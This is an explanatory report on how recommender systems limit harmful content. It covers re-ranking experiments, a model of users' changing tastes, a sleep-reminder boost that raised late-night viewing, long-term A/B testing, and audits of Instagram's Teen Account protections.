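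The findings conflict less than they appear to. The ten-day experiment on X could easily have missed a loss of 10%, so its lack of a significant result doesn't contradict the loss from hiding toxic posts. In both of the longer experiments, people spent less time on Facebook. Only the increase on X clearly conflicts with these losses, and it is an average over five rankers, four of which did not target toxicity.

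Whether toxic posts are hidden or demoted probably matters too, since users can still reach a demoted post by scrolling far enough. Hiding may do particular damage in comment threads, which don't have a feed's almost endless supply of other posts. If five of a thread's 12 comments are toxic, hiding them leaves only seven, and the remaining replies may no longer make sense. The two bridging rankers reordered comments without removing any.

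The second ranker also moved constructive posts up as it moved toxic ones down. The companion survey to the hiding experiment suggested that curiosity about an argument keeps people reading. If so, thoughtful disagreement might keep some of the same people reading.

The experiments also targeted different kinds of posts. Piccardi and colleagues demoted only political posts, and the hostile ones drew slightly fewer likes than other political posts. Toxicity classifiers also catch insults about sport, celebrities and neighbours, and these insults may be more entertaining than party politics.

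None of the three experiments can separate these explanations. A new experiment could do so by using the same classifier throughout and randomly assigning people to have toxic posts hidden, demoted or left alone. A fourth group could have an equal number of random posts hidden, to measure how much of the loss in engagement comes from the gaps that hidden posts leave in the feed.

### Phones, dropouts and authors

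Most people use social media mainly on their phones, where these extensions don't work. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, but even they could see unchanged feeds on their phones. The researchers therefore expect that a platform that changed its ranking on every device would reduce polarization more than their experiment did. The same reasoning applies to the loss of engagement. If people see 40% of their feed on a desktop and both effects grow in proportion to the share of the feed that is re-ranked, a platform-wide change would multiply both the fall in polarization and the fall in time spent on Facebook by 2.5.

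Phones also make a drop in time spent harder to interpret. Someone who gets bored with a re-ranked feed on a laptop may open the same platform's app on their phone instead. The extension then records a drop even though the person's total time on the platform hasn't fallen.

Many people left the longer experiment early. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey, and only 3,739 answered the last survey in January 2025. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between groups, so comparing the groups is probably fair. But those who stayed tolerated an extension that made every feed a second or two slower. They may be unusually patient or attached to social media, and less committed users might react more strongly to a changed feed. Democrats and people who lean Democratic made up 62% of the sample.

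The largest gap in these experiments is that they gave people no reason to change what they post. When an extension demotes a politician's insults in a few thousand feeds, the politician loses hardly any readers. If X demoted those insults for everybody, the politician would soon notice. Stray and colleagues expect creators to become more constructive in response, which would make the benefit larger. Some might instead learn to phrase the same hostility in ways that the classifier misses. Users' friends would also see fewer hostile posts, so they would have fewer to pass on.

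### Who decides which political speech to demote

A rule against hostility can affect one party more than the other even if it mentions neither. In the X experiment, 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds counted as hostile under the eight questions, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds. Some of the hostile posts may have come from the other side, so the figures don't show which party's supporters write more of them. But a platform that adopted the rule would change Republicans' political feeds more, and many people would take that as proof of bias. Facebook has already faced this accusation over its "hate bait" classifier.

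If one party really did post more calls for violence, setting quotas so that both parties lose the same share of posts would mean judging that party by a looser standard.

The wording of the questions also involves political judgment. In the prompt for the eighth attitude, a biased post may discuss "a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which describes most political argument. A post can't be flagged on this question alone, because the threshold is four points. The toxicity ranker's penalty for moral outrage raises a similar problem, since outrage is common both in smear campaigns and in honest reports of injustice.

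Piccardi and colleagues tried to limit the damage from such errors by demoting posts instead of deleting them. "We didn't remove anything," Jia told Northeastern University's news site, citing concerns about censorship. But most users are unlikely to see a post that falls 160 places, and its author wouldn't know it had been demoted. If a platform did this, it would face the same objections as any other hidden demotion.

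How much error people should accept depends partly on the benefit, which is still uncertain. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in support for political violence or in empathy for the other party, and they note that researchers disagree about whether affective polarization leads to violence or undemocratic behaviour. Feeling two degrees warmer towards one's political opponents is worthwhile, but it only weakly justifies secretly demoting lawful political speech.

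Users could decide for themselves whether to have their feeds re-ranked. Everyone in these experiments had agreed to install an extension that changed their feed, and a platform could offer the same ranking as a setting and publish its questions and weights. The people who most enjoy hostile posts would presumably leave it off, so both the overall effect and the loss of engagement would be smaller than if the platform imposed the ranking on everyone.

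## When users and the ranking model adapt to a constraint

The browser-extension experiments changed people's feeds for ten days to six months. A platform that limits harmful content may keep the limit for years, during which users and the ranking model can both change. What people watch may alter what they want to watch next, and the ranking model retrains on their behavior. A penalty set to the right Lagrange multiplier at launch may therefore no longer keep harm at the chosen level a year later.

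### Harm that a perfect filter doesn't stop

In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of users whose tastes change. The six researchers, three of whom work at Meta, assume that the platform has a perfect hard filter, so it never recommends anything harmful. Users can still find harmful material elsewhere on the internet, and how much it appeals to them depends partly on what they have been watching. For example, a feed of strict-diet videos might break no rules but still make someone more interested in videos that glorify starvation.

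The state of the model is the user's current taste profile, w, which is a list of numbers. Each item has a profile v of the same length. An item's score for the user is

s = exp(v · w)

where v · w multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The score is high when the item matches the user's tastes.

The recommendation policy sets the probability of showing each possible selection of harmless items. The user then either clicks on a recommended item or ignores the recommendations and chooses from everything available, including harmful items. Write S for the total score of the recommended items, H for that of the harmful items and T for that of all items. Then

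P(click) = S / (S + c)

P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × H / T

where a larger c makes users more likely to ignore the recommendations. The platform tries to maximise P(click) − λ × P(harm).

If tastes never change, the best policy is the same for every value of λ. H and T don't depend on what is recommended, so the platform can reduce harm only by getting more clicks. The best policy is to recommend whatever the user is most likely to click on, as an ordinary engagement ranking would.

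This result doesn't mean that subtracting a harm score from a post's ranking score is useless, because that penalty lowers posts that are probably harmful, and in this model the platform can recommend only harmless posts.

### How tastes drift and settle

Chee and colleagues then let each choice pull the user's tastes towards the chosen item:

next w = βw₀ + αv + (1 − α − β)w

Here w₀ is the user's inherent taste profile and v is the profile of the item the user chose. α sets how strongly the item attracts the user, and β sets how strongly the inherent tastes pull the user back. The researchers average over the items the user might choose, and they let α differ between harmful and harmless items.

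At the stationary point, these pulls balance and the profile stops changing. If α is the same for every item, the stationary profile is

w* = (βw₀ + αv̄) / (β + α)

where v̄ is the average profile of the items the user chooses. But v̄ itself depends on the user's tastes, so the formula doesn't give w* directly. A computer can start with a guess, work out what such a user would choose, put the result into the formula and repeat until the profile stops changing. Chee and colleagues prove that this leads to a single stationary point for each policy if the item profiles are small enough. They judge policies by the clicks and harm at that point, which represents the long run.

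### Two visits, with invented numbers

Suppose that on each visit the platform recommends either a strict-diet video or a cooking video. A third video, which glorifies starvation, is available only elsewhere. The table gives invented scores for an average user on the first visit and on the second visit after each possible first recommendation.

| Video | First visit | Second visit, after the diet video | Second visit, after the cookery video |
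|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diet | 8 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Cookery | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Glorifies starvation | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

With c = 2, the diet video has an 8/10 = 80% chance of a click on the first visit, and the cookery video has a 6/8 = 75% chance. The harmful video has 1/15 of the total score. The chance of harm is therefore 20% × 1/15 = 1.3% if the platform recommends the diet video and 25% × 1/15 = 1.7% if it recommends the cookery video. The diet video has a higher chance of a click and a lower chance of harm, so the platform would choose it whatever λ is.

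If the platform recommends the diet video again on the second visit, the chance of a click is still 80%, but the chance of harm quadruples to 5.3%. Engineers who monitored only clicks would see no change. Recommending the cookery video twice keeps the chance of a click at 75% and lowers the chance of harm to 1.25%.

Over both visits, the diet video gets an average of 0.10 more clicks than the cookery video and leads to 0.0375 more harmful choices. The cookery video is therefore the better recommendation if λ is above 0.10/0.0375, or about 2.7. A platform that calculates only one visit ahead would miss this, however large it made λ.

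By the second visit, it is too late to switch from the diet video. A user who has already received it has only a 60% chance of clicking on the cookery video and a 10.7% chance of choosing the harmful video, so the diet video again looks better on both measures.

### Algorithms that plan for drift

Alternating optimisation does not solve this problem, because each step treats the user's tastes as fixed. The platform finds the best recommendations for the user's present tastes, calculates where those tastes will settle, finds the best recommendations for the new tastes, and repeats. In the example, it would choose the diet video, find that the video was still the best choice, and stop, whatever the value of λ.

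Chee and colleagues prove that this method can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. However, because clicks and harm are both probabilities, the gap can be arbitrarily large only if λ is too.

Their own algorithm calculates how a slight change in the policy would affect clicks and harm, both directly and by changing the tastes that users settle into. There is no formula for those tastes, but a result from calculus, the implicit function theorem, gives the rate at which they change with the policy. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that improves the long-run result. It can get stuck at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the researchers ran it from nine starting points and kept the best result.

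They tested it on simulated users whose initial tastes came from real MovieLens ratings. For each of five genres, they used 100 users and 100 films, and counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" for violence, nudity, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. The table compares the new algorithm with a policy that always recommends the best film for the user's initial tastes.

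| Genre | Clicks, initial tastes | Clicks, new algorithm | Harm, initial tastes | Harm, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 77.8% | 81.0% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Adventure | 64.5% | 67.6% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Comedy | 64.5% | 71.7% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Fantasy | 60.3% | 64.9% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Science fiction | 74.9% | 81.2% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

The new algorithm reduced harm by 15% to 31% and got more clicks. The "up to 77% better" in the paper's introduction comes from a comparison with recommending films at random. Alternating optimisation hardly helped with action films or science fiction. For fantasy films, it led to as much harm as the new algorithm and slightly more clicks (66.2%), although the paper claims that the new algorithm did better on both measures in every genre.

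These results are probably too optimistic for a real platform. The algorithm planned with the same equations that governed the simulated users, whereas a platform would have to estimate how its users' tastes change. The researchers also assumed rather impressionable users. With α = 0.5 for harmless films and β = 0.15, about three quarters of a user's settled tastes come from what the user has been choosing.

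The lack of a trade-off between clicks and harm also results partly from how the model is set up. In the model, a user who clicks on a recommendation can't choose a harmful item on that visit, while real users can do both in one evening.

Changing λ had little effect on clicks or harm, and the algorithm reduced harm even with λ set to zero. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from predicting how users' tastes would change rather than from the penalty. The algorithm's advantage over alternating optimisation also disappeared as harmful films became more attractive relative to harmless ones, which is when a platform would need it most.

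### The sleep reminders that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied real users of one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. To discourage late-night viewing, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it boosted these videos for a randomly chosen 10% of users.

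Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted reminders by adding a constant to their ranking scores. The boost made a reminder more likely to reach the feed but didn't guarantee it. The platform turned the boost off for each user after they had received one reminder.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, the boosted group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, and the boost directly changed at most one of them.

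The effect was much larger among people whose reminder resulted from the boost. Their late-night use rose by 93% of the average user's late-night use. But people on the app at 3 a.m. probably use it more at night than the average user, so the increase was likely less than 93% of their own usual late-night use.

Some of the increase lasted long after the boost ended. The table gives weekly estimates, which differ slightly from the daily ones above.

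| Increase over the control group | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | 13.8% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Total use | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | Not significant |

The lasting increase in late-night use is clear in all eight weeks. The evidence on total use is weaker because the increase was significant for only six weeks, and in three of those only at the 10% level.

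### What the ranking model may have learned

Luo and colleagues think the ranking model had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It seldom showed these users any, so it got little data that could correct the estimate. The boost showed them celebrity videos, and the model learned from their responses. The researchers call this forced exploration.

They formalise the idea with a platform that estimates the right share of celebrity videos as m, when the share that would suit the user best is θ. New data move the estimate to

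new estimate = (1 − ω)m + ωθ

where ω is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. Changing the recommendations is costly, so the platform does so only if the estimate has moved far enough. Luo and colleagues call the range of smaller movements the inaction zone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is 2%, θ is 6% and the platform ignores movements of less than one percentage point. Ordinary data with an ω of 0.1 raise the estimate to 2.4%, so the platform changes nothing. Data from the boost with an ω of 0.5 raise it to 4%. The platform then doubles the share of celebrity videos to 4%, where it stays after the boost ends.

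Several results fit this explanation. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9% larger share of the boosted group's recommendations than of the control group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share. The shares of videos about books and cars fell by about 2% each. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment. Time spent on live streams, which the boosted feed doesn't rank, did not change. If the reminders had simply made people fonder of the app, they would probably have watched more live streams too.

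The reminders might instead have worked as adverts for celebrity videos. To test this, the researchers split viewing into two parts:

videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommendations watched

The share of recommended videos that people watched rose in almost every category, with no clear link to how closely the category was related to celebrities. An advert should raise people's willingness to watch mainly for celebrity videos and similar ones, so Luo and colleagues infer that the ranking model had also become better at choosing videos within each category.

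Because assignment was random, the boost almost certainly increased late-night use, but the reason is less certain. After the campaign, celebrity videos rose only from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.04%, a relative increase of 0.6%. That change is small even if it occurred entirely among the users who received a reminder because of the boost, so most of the lasting effect would have to come from better choices within categories, which the researchers did not observe directly.

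Habit could also explain much of the pattern. Someone who stays up late for a week may keep doing so, and the ranking model would learn from the extra viewing. If people prefer games and anime at 3 a.m., those categories would gain even if the model had learned nothing about celebrities. Luo and colleagues reject this explanation because they expect habit to repeat old viewing patterns rather than change the mix of categories, but a new habit of watching late could change the mix.

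The researchers also tested whether the change was largest among users who had previously received a moderate number of celebrity videos. They expected this because the model had the most left to learn about those users. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

The platform could settle the question by giving a third group the boosted reminders but keeping its responses out of the training data. If that group's late-night use still stayed high for weeks, learning by the ranking model could not be the main cause.

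### A boost is not a ban

The platform tried to reduce harm by promoting harmless videos rather than removing or demoting harmful ones, so the campaign is not evidence that filters backfire. Luo and colleagues list the demotion of harmful content as a subject for future research. If their explanation is right, their experiment shows how an intervention can become training data.

Unlike the boost, which produced data about videos that the ranking model had rarely shown, a filter would probably cut off data about the videos it removes. The model's estimates of how much users like those videos would then go out of date. This wouldn't matter while the filter was running, but if the platform later replaced it with a penalty, outdated, overly high engagement predictions could outweigh the penalty.

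The ranking model also learns from the posts that replace the removed ones. If strict-diet videos replace videos that glorify starvation and users like them, the model will recommend more of them, much as in the two-visit example. But learning can also strengthen a limit. When Li and colleagues sorted YouTube's recommendations by harm, YouTube's own later recommendations became less harmful.

### How to test for adaptation

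A platform can test for this kind of learning by continuing to compare the two groups after it turns an intervention off. If the groups still differ weeks later, the users, the ranking model or both have changed. An A/B test that stopped on the last day of the sleep campaign would have measured the increase in late-night use but not how long it lasted.

For a permanent limit, the platform needs a long-term holdout group of users who keep the old system for comparison while everyone else gets the new one. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls on platforms to run such experiments continuously for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them.

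A year is a reasonable length for a test, because effects can keep growing for months. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) collects examples. YouTube tested more varied recommendations for over four months, and the increase in daily viewers grew over time. When the music service Pandora changed how many adverts it played, some effects after a year were more than double those at two months. Neither test concerned harmful content, but in both, users took time to react.

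Teams running long tests also need to count the users who leave. Simionato (2026) points out in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* that a change can raise engagement at first and look neutral later, yet still lose value because users have left. If harmful posts drive away the people they upset, average engagement among the remaining users could still look healthy.

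The platform should record what the ranking model recommends as well as what users watch. Suppose harmful videos fall from 1% to 0.5% of recommendations, but the share of them that users watch rises from 30% to 50%. Harmful views then fall only from 0.30 to 0.25 per 100 recommendations. A platform that recorded only views could conclude that the limit was weak, even though it had halved harmful recommendations. Neither measure would capture the harm that Chee and colleagues describe, because it happens on other sites. A platform would need surveys, or perhaps users' searches, to detect it.

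Comparison groups are less reliable when one ranking model learns from all users. In the sleep experiment, the boosted group's responses could have changed the control group's recommendations too, so the true effect may be larger than the measured one. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) reports signs of such interference in a recommender with millions of users.

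The simplest solution is to train a separate model for each group, using only that group's data. But a holdout group of 1% of users would then have a model trained on a hundredth of the data, and the group's feed might be worse for that reason alone. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes training on everyone's data but giving each example a weight that corrects for the group it came from. This works only if the platform can estimate the weights accurately.

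Exempting a holdout group from a limit on harmful content also raises an ethical problem, because those users keep seeing posts the platform believes are harmful. The platform could reduce the risk by filtering the most dangerous content for everyone, leaving children out of the holdout group, and testing only the demotion of borderline posts. It would then learn least about the strictest limits and about how limits affect children.

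## Instagram Teen Accounts: a content limit by age and the tests of it

Instagram applies its strictest content limits to users under 18. Since September 2024, it has automatically placed teenagers in Teen Accounts, which are private by default, restrict who can message them and filter what they see. Meta ranks some borderline posts lower for adults but tries to hide a wider range of posts from teenagers, so the limit works as a hard filter that depends on age.

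### What Meta promises

Some of these limits are older than Teen Accounts. Instagram introduced its Sensitive Content Control setting in 2021 and later made the strictest version the default for users under 16. Meta's *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (January 2024) announced further limits for teenagers on Instagram and Facebook.

When Meta launched Teen Accounts, it sorted unsuitable posts into three groups. It removed posts that broke its rules for all users. It hid some others, such as sexually suggestive pictures of nearly naked people, from teenagers even if a friend had posted them. It left a broader group, including videos of fights and posts promoting cosmetic surgery, out of recommendations.

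Meta made the standard stricter in October 2025, using the criteria for films rated suitable from age 13. *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (Meta, 2025) says Instagram would also hide or stop recommending posts with strong language, certain risky stunts or marijuana paraphernalia. Everyone under 18 now needs a parent's permission to loosen their settings, whereas 16- and 17-year-olds could previously do so themselves unless a parent supervised the account. Parents can also choose a stricter setting, Limited Content.

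The new standard covers recommendations, the main feed, Stories and comments, including posts from accounts the teenager follows. X, by contrast, relaxes its safety checks for authors the viewer follows. Instagram also stops teenagers from following accounts that regularly share unsuitable posts and from opening links to such posts in messages, and it blocks more search terms.

Meta reworded its announcement in December 2025 and again in March 2026 after feedback from the Motion Picture Association, which runs the American film ratings. Meta now says that the ratings inspired its policies and that the association neither rates Instagram's content nor endorses its settings. The policies did not change. Meta describes the standard as a goal and admits that teenagers may occasionally see suggestive content or hear strong language.

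Meta first released the October 2025 version in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. By June 2026 it had extended the version worldwide and to Facebook and Messenger, according to Help Net Security's *Meta adds stricter guardrails for teen feeds* (2026).

### Two estimates behind one filter

To hide a post from a teenager, Meta has to recognise that the user is under 18 and that the post is unsuitable. It also has to apply the filter wherever the post could appear. If errors at each step are independent,

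share blocked = share of teenagers recognised × share of views on filtered routes × recall

Suppose Instagram would otherwise show teenagers 1,000 unsuitable posts. If Meta recognises 90% of teenagers, filters the routes that account for 90% of views and has a classifier with 80% recall, it blocks about 65% of the posts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8) and still shows about 350.

The age estimate starts with the birthday a user enters. A child who joins at 10 by claiming to be 13 will have an adult account at 15. Meta therefore also uses a model to try to find teenagers whose accounts list adult birthdays. Lowering this model's threshold to catch more teenagers would also restrict more adults. A 2026 report described in LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* found that platforms now widely use such age checks, but inconsistently and largely without audits.

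The content estimate needs a classifier trained to identify posts that are unsuitable for teenagers. A post can be acceptable for adults but unsuitable for a 13-year-old, so a classifier trained to detect rule violations may give it a score close to zero. Lowering that classifier's threshold for teenagers wouldn't help much with such a post.

### The September 2025 test

The most detailed outside test of these protections is Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook director turned whistleblower, worked on it with researchers at New York University and Northeastern University and with several child-safety groups. They did a test-account audit, running accounts with set behaviour and recording what the platform showed them.

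Béjar ran the first tests in March 2025, and university researchers joined him for a second round in June and July. They created accounts on iPhones with ages under 18 and kept the default settings, as a parent might when giving a child a new phone. They tested the accounts immediately and again after two weeks. They also created accounts for supervising parents, and for adults and teenagers who would try to contact or bully the teen accounts.

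Meta's website listed 53 safety announcements, and the team tested 47 of them. It graded a tool red if Instagram had removed it or if a user could get around it by accident or in under three minutes. A working tool got yellow if it had a serious limitation, such as reducing harm without preventing it or being off by default. A tool that worked as described got green.

| Type of tool | Tested | Green | Yellow | Red |
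|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Time spent | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Age checks and parental controls | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 47 | 8 | 9 | 30 |

All eight tools for sensitive content failed, but only two were filters on what Instagram shows. Instagram had removed two others, which were for reporting people in distress. Three dealt with search, and the last let users mark posts as "not interested", which had little or no effect.

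On the strictest setting, the two filters let sexual content, Reels of people breaking bones, and posts promoting self-harm reach the test accounts. In the second round, new accounts received some sensitive posts from the start. After the testers searched for suicide, self-harm and body image, the accounts received posts about those subjects, and two weeks later harmful posts were appearing in the home feed, Explore, Reels and search. The ranking model had presumably learned from the searches.

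Instagram's search filter blocked certain exact terms, but testers could get around it by misspelling a term or searching in Spanish, and autocomplete suggested harmful accounts when they had typed only part of a phrase. In some cases, Meta's AI assistant identified a misspelled query as being about self-harm, while the results on the same screen still included accounts with self-harm content. Meta therefore already had a model that could identify such queries, but its search filter wasn't using it effectively.

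Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative" in a reply printed in Castanet's *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. The company argued that the researchers had misstated how its tools work, and that teenagers with the new accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

Meta and its critics could both be right about sensitive content. A filter that blocks 65% of unsuitable posts makes a real difference, but a tester who keeps scrolling will still find some of the rest. That filter would get the same grade as one that blocks nothing, and Fairplay makes no claim about how often teenagers see harmful posts.

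### What Meta's own researchers found

Meta can measure how often teenagers see harmful content because it has records of what they see. In October 2025, Reuters described an internal study that did this, in a story reprinted by Deccan Chronicle as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then examined samples of the posts those teenagers had seen over three months.

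They looked for what they called "eating disorder adjacent" content. This included posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, judged people's body types or discussed disordered eating. Instagram permits such posts, but Meta's own advisers had urged it to show teenagers fewer of them.

| Share of posts seen | 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies | The other 926 |
|---|---|---|
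| Related to eating disorders or body image | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All provocative or distressing categories | 27% | 13.6% |

If everyone saw the same number of posts, the first group made up 19% of the teenagers but received 43% of the body-related posts.

The study also found that Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that Meta thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. In the earlier example, tools with a recall of 1.5% would block about 12 of the 1,000 posts. The researchers were not very surprised, because Meta had built the tools to find posts that break its rules and had only recently begun work on a classifier for this kind of content.

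The 98.5% figure may also make the tools look worse than they were. If the researchers calculated it from posts that teenagers had already seen, it leaves out everything the tools had removed. The survey also predates Teen Accounts, so the figure does not describe today's filter. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that since July 2025 the company had halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers saw on Instagram. Reuters does not report the starting level, so this could mean a fall from 10% to 5% of posts or from 0.2% to 0.1%.

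### Why the association does not show cause

The posts may have made these teenagers feel worse. But teenagers who already felt bad about their bodies might also have sought out such posts or watched them for longer, and the ranking model would then have shown them more. Meta's researchers pointed out that their data could not establish which came first.

Something else could also have caused both the exposure and the bad feelings. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers do competitive dance. Body-related posts make up 12% of the dancers' feeds and 3% of everyone else's, and 60% of the dancers feel bad about their bodies because of pressure in training, compared with 10% of the others. Body-related posts then make up an average of 8.4% of the feeds of the 200 teenagers who feel bad, and 3.9% of the feeds of the other 800. The first group's exposure is more than double the second's, even though the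 posts in this example have no effect on anyone's feelings.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Meta could show fewer body-related posts to a randomly chosen half of teenagers and ask both halves the same questions a few months later. If the teenagers who were shown fewer of these posts felt better than the others, the posts must have been part of the cause.

Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics professor who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. That is plausible, but the published figures don't separate recommended posts from posts by accounts the teenagers had chosen to follow. Even so, Meta has a good reason to limit such posts without waiting for proof of cause, because teenagers who already felt bad about their bodies saw three times as many of them as other teenagers did.

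### Four ways the limit can fail

Outside testers and Meta have mostly looked for different failures, so a good result on one test says little about the others.

| Failure | Example | Test that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong age | A 15-year-old's account has an adult birthday | Compare account ages with the known ages of real teenagers |
| Missed content | The classifier passes a dangerous stunt | Label a random sample of posts that teenagers saw |
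| Uncovered route | A misspelled search leads to harmful accounts | Try each route with test accounts |
| Harmful quantity | A tenth of a feed is lawful posts about thin bodies | Record everything a real user sees for weeks |

Test accounts with a teenager's birthday can't reveal the first failure, because Instagram already treats them as teenagers. Fairplay found signs of a related failure when Instagram repeatedly recommended Reels in which children said they were as young as six.

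Meta has asked parents to rate posts to measure how much inappropriate content its limits miss. In September 2025 it showed parents in the United States and Britain posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers, and fewer than 2% of the posts struck most parents as inappropriate. By this measure, a post that 40% of parents object to counts as appropriate. For a teenager who sees 200 recommended posts a day, 2% would be four a day.

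Test accounts are best at finding routes that the content limit doesn't cover, because one success proves that a route exists. Reporter.gr's *«Παραθυράκια» στους λογαριασμούς ανηλίκων στο Instagram για παρακολούθηση βίαιου περιεχομένου* describes a June 2025 test in which researchers at the Tech Transparency Project clicked on a hashtag for fights from a 15-year-old's account and got violent videos. When they went back to the tab that lists accounts, the content restrictions had disappeared, and they found more than two dozen accounts that posted fights. Meta denied that this was a loophole and removed some of the content for breaking its rules.

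Rating posts one at a time can't detect the fourth failure, in which individually acceptable posts add up. A parent or a filter may reasonably allow a single video about a strict diet. But at 200 posts a day, the shares in Meta's study come to 21 body-related posts for one group and about seven for the other. A daily cap on body-related posts could limit this.

If the classifier recognises only half of these posts, though, a daily cap of 10 recognised posts allows about 20 in total. Help Net Security reported in June 2026 that Meta was exploring ways to reduce repeated exposure to certain types of content, which suggests Meta acknowledges the problem.

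### What test accounts cannot show about real users

Researchers decide what a test account searches for, watches and skips, and those choices affect what the ranking model recommends. When The Wall Street Journal found in 2024 that Instagram was recommending sexual videos to teenagers' accounts, Meta called the test an artificial experiment that did not match how teenagers use the app. That objection is fair when testers seek out harmful posts, though some real teenagers do that too, but it is weaker when an account receives such posts before searching for anything.

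In another test cited by Fairplay, 97% of the Reels recommended to a supposed 15-year-old girl were likely to be harmful, particularly in large amounts. The result shows how bad one feed can get, but it isn't evidence of how many girls have a similar feed.

Testers also sometimes report the share of accounts that received at least one harmful post, which depends heavily on how long they scroll. If one recommendation in 1,000 is harmful, an account that views 500 posts has a 39% chance of seeing at least one, and an account that views 3,000 has a 95% chance. Every test account could therefore receive harmful content whether the filter is fairly good or very bad.

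If a test account sees no harmful posts among 300 recommendations, the rate for similar accounts is probably below 1%, but not necessarily zero. Audits with test accounts also can't measure how posts affect teenagers, which requires surveys or experiments with real teenagers.

### Evidence from 2026

i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* reports on a larger test that researchers at the same two universities ran from December 2025 to June 2026, with support from the nonprofit Heat Initiative. The test covered 86 child-safety features on Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. A feature passed only if it worked as the company described and a child could realistically find and use it.

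According to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*, 51 features failed. Nine were missing, 34 were broken, and eight worked but were too hard to find. On Instagram, 20 of 29 features (69%) failed, compared with 64% graded red in 2025. The two figures are based on different lists and criteria, so they don't show that Instagram got worse. Duffy reported in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* that the companies largely disputed the findings.

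Many features on the four platforms relied on lists of blocked terms, which users could get around by misspelling a term. Meta had said in October 2025 that it was working to block misspelled terms on Instagram. Safe defaults, such as Instagram making new teen accounts private, worked better.

Meta commissioned its own test from Alice, a safety company formerly called ActiveFence. Alice found that accounts on Instagram's default teen setting saw 68% less mature content than teenagers on a competitor's platform, and accounts on Limited Content saw 96% less. Help Net Security doesn't name the competitor or give the underlying rates. If mature content made up 10% of the posts teenagers saw on the other platform, it would make up 3.2% on Instagram's default setting.

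The gaps Alice found may be the more useful part of its work. It found a few accounts that Meta's detection had missed, then retested them after Meta changed the system. It also found videos of "car surfing" (riding on the outside of a moving car). Meta already restricted "subway surfing" for teenagers, but its policies did not mention cars until Alice found the videos. A new stunt can get past the filter even when the classifier applies every existing rule correctly.

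Evidence from a federal trial in California is relevant to how far outsiders can rely on Meta's own measurements. According to Loupia (2026), in *Instagram aurait caché à son patron des données sur la sécurité*, a Meta lawyer ordered staff in 2023 to delete some statistics on teenagers' safety from an internal presentation. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied telling anyone to restrict his access to such figures. The episode doesn't show that the filter failed, but only Meta can routinely count what all teenagers see, so it matters whether the people in charge of Instagram receive those counts.

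In December 2026, Instagram began letting American teenagers opt out of its algorithm as part of a settlement over social media harms (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). Opting out could reduce the amount of harmful content teenagers see if it stops the ranking model from showing more body-related posts to those who linger on them. It wouldn't help when Instagram has the wrong age for a user or when moderation misses a harmful post.

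It may also reach few of the teenagers who need it. Novaknown's *Instagram’s Teen ‘Break’ Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026) reports that a former Meta data scientist testified in August that only 0.18% of teenage users had switched on Instagram's optional break reminders in the first half of 2022. By contrast, Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* quotes Meta as reporting in 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions of their Teen Accounts.

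## Legal duties: the British children's codes and the European case against TikTok

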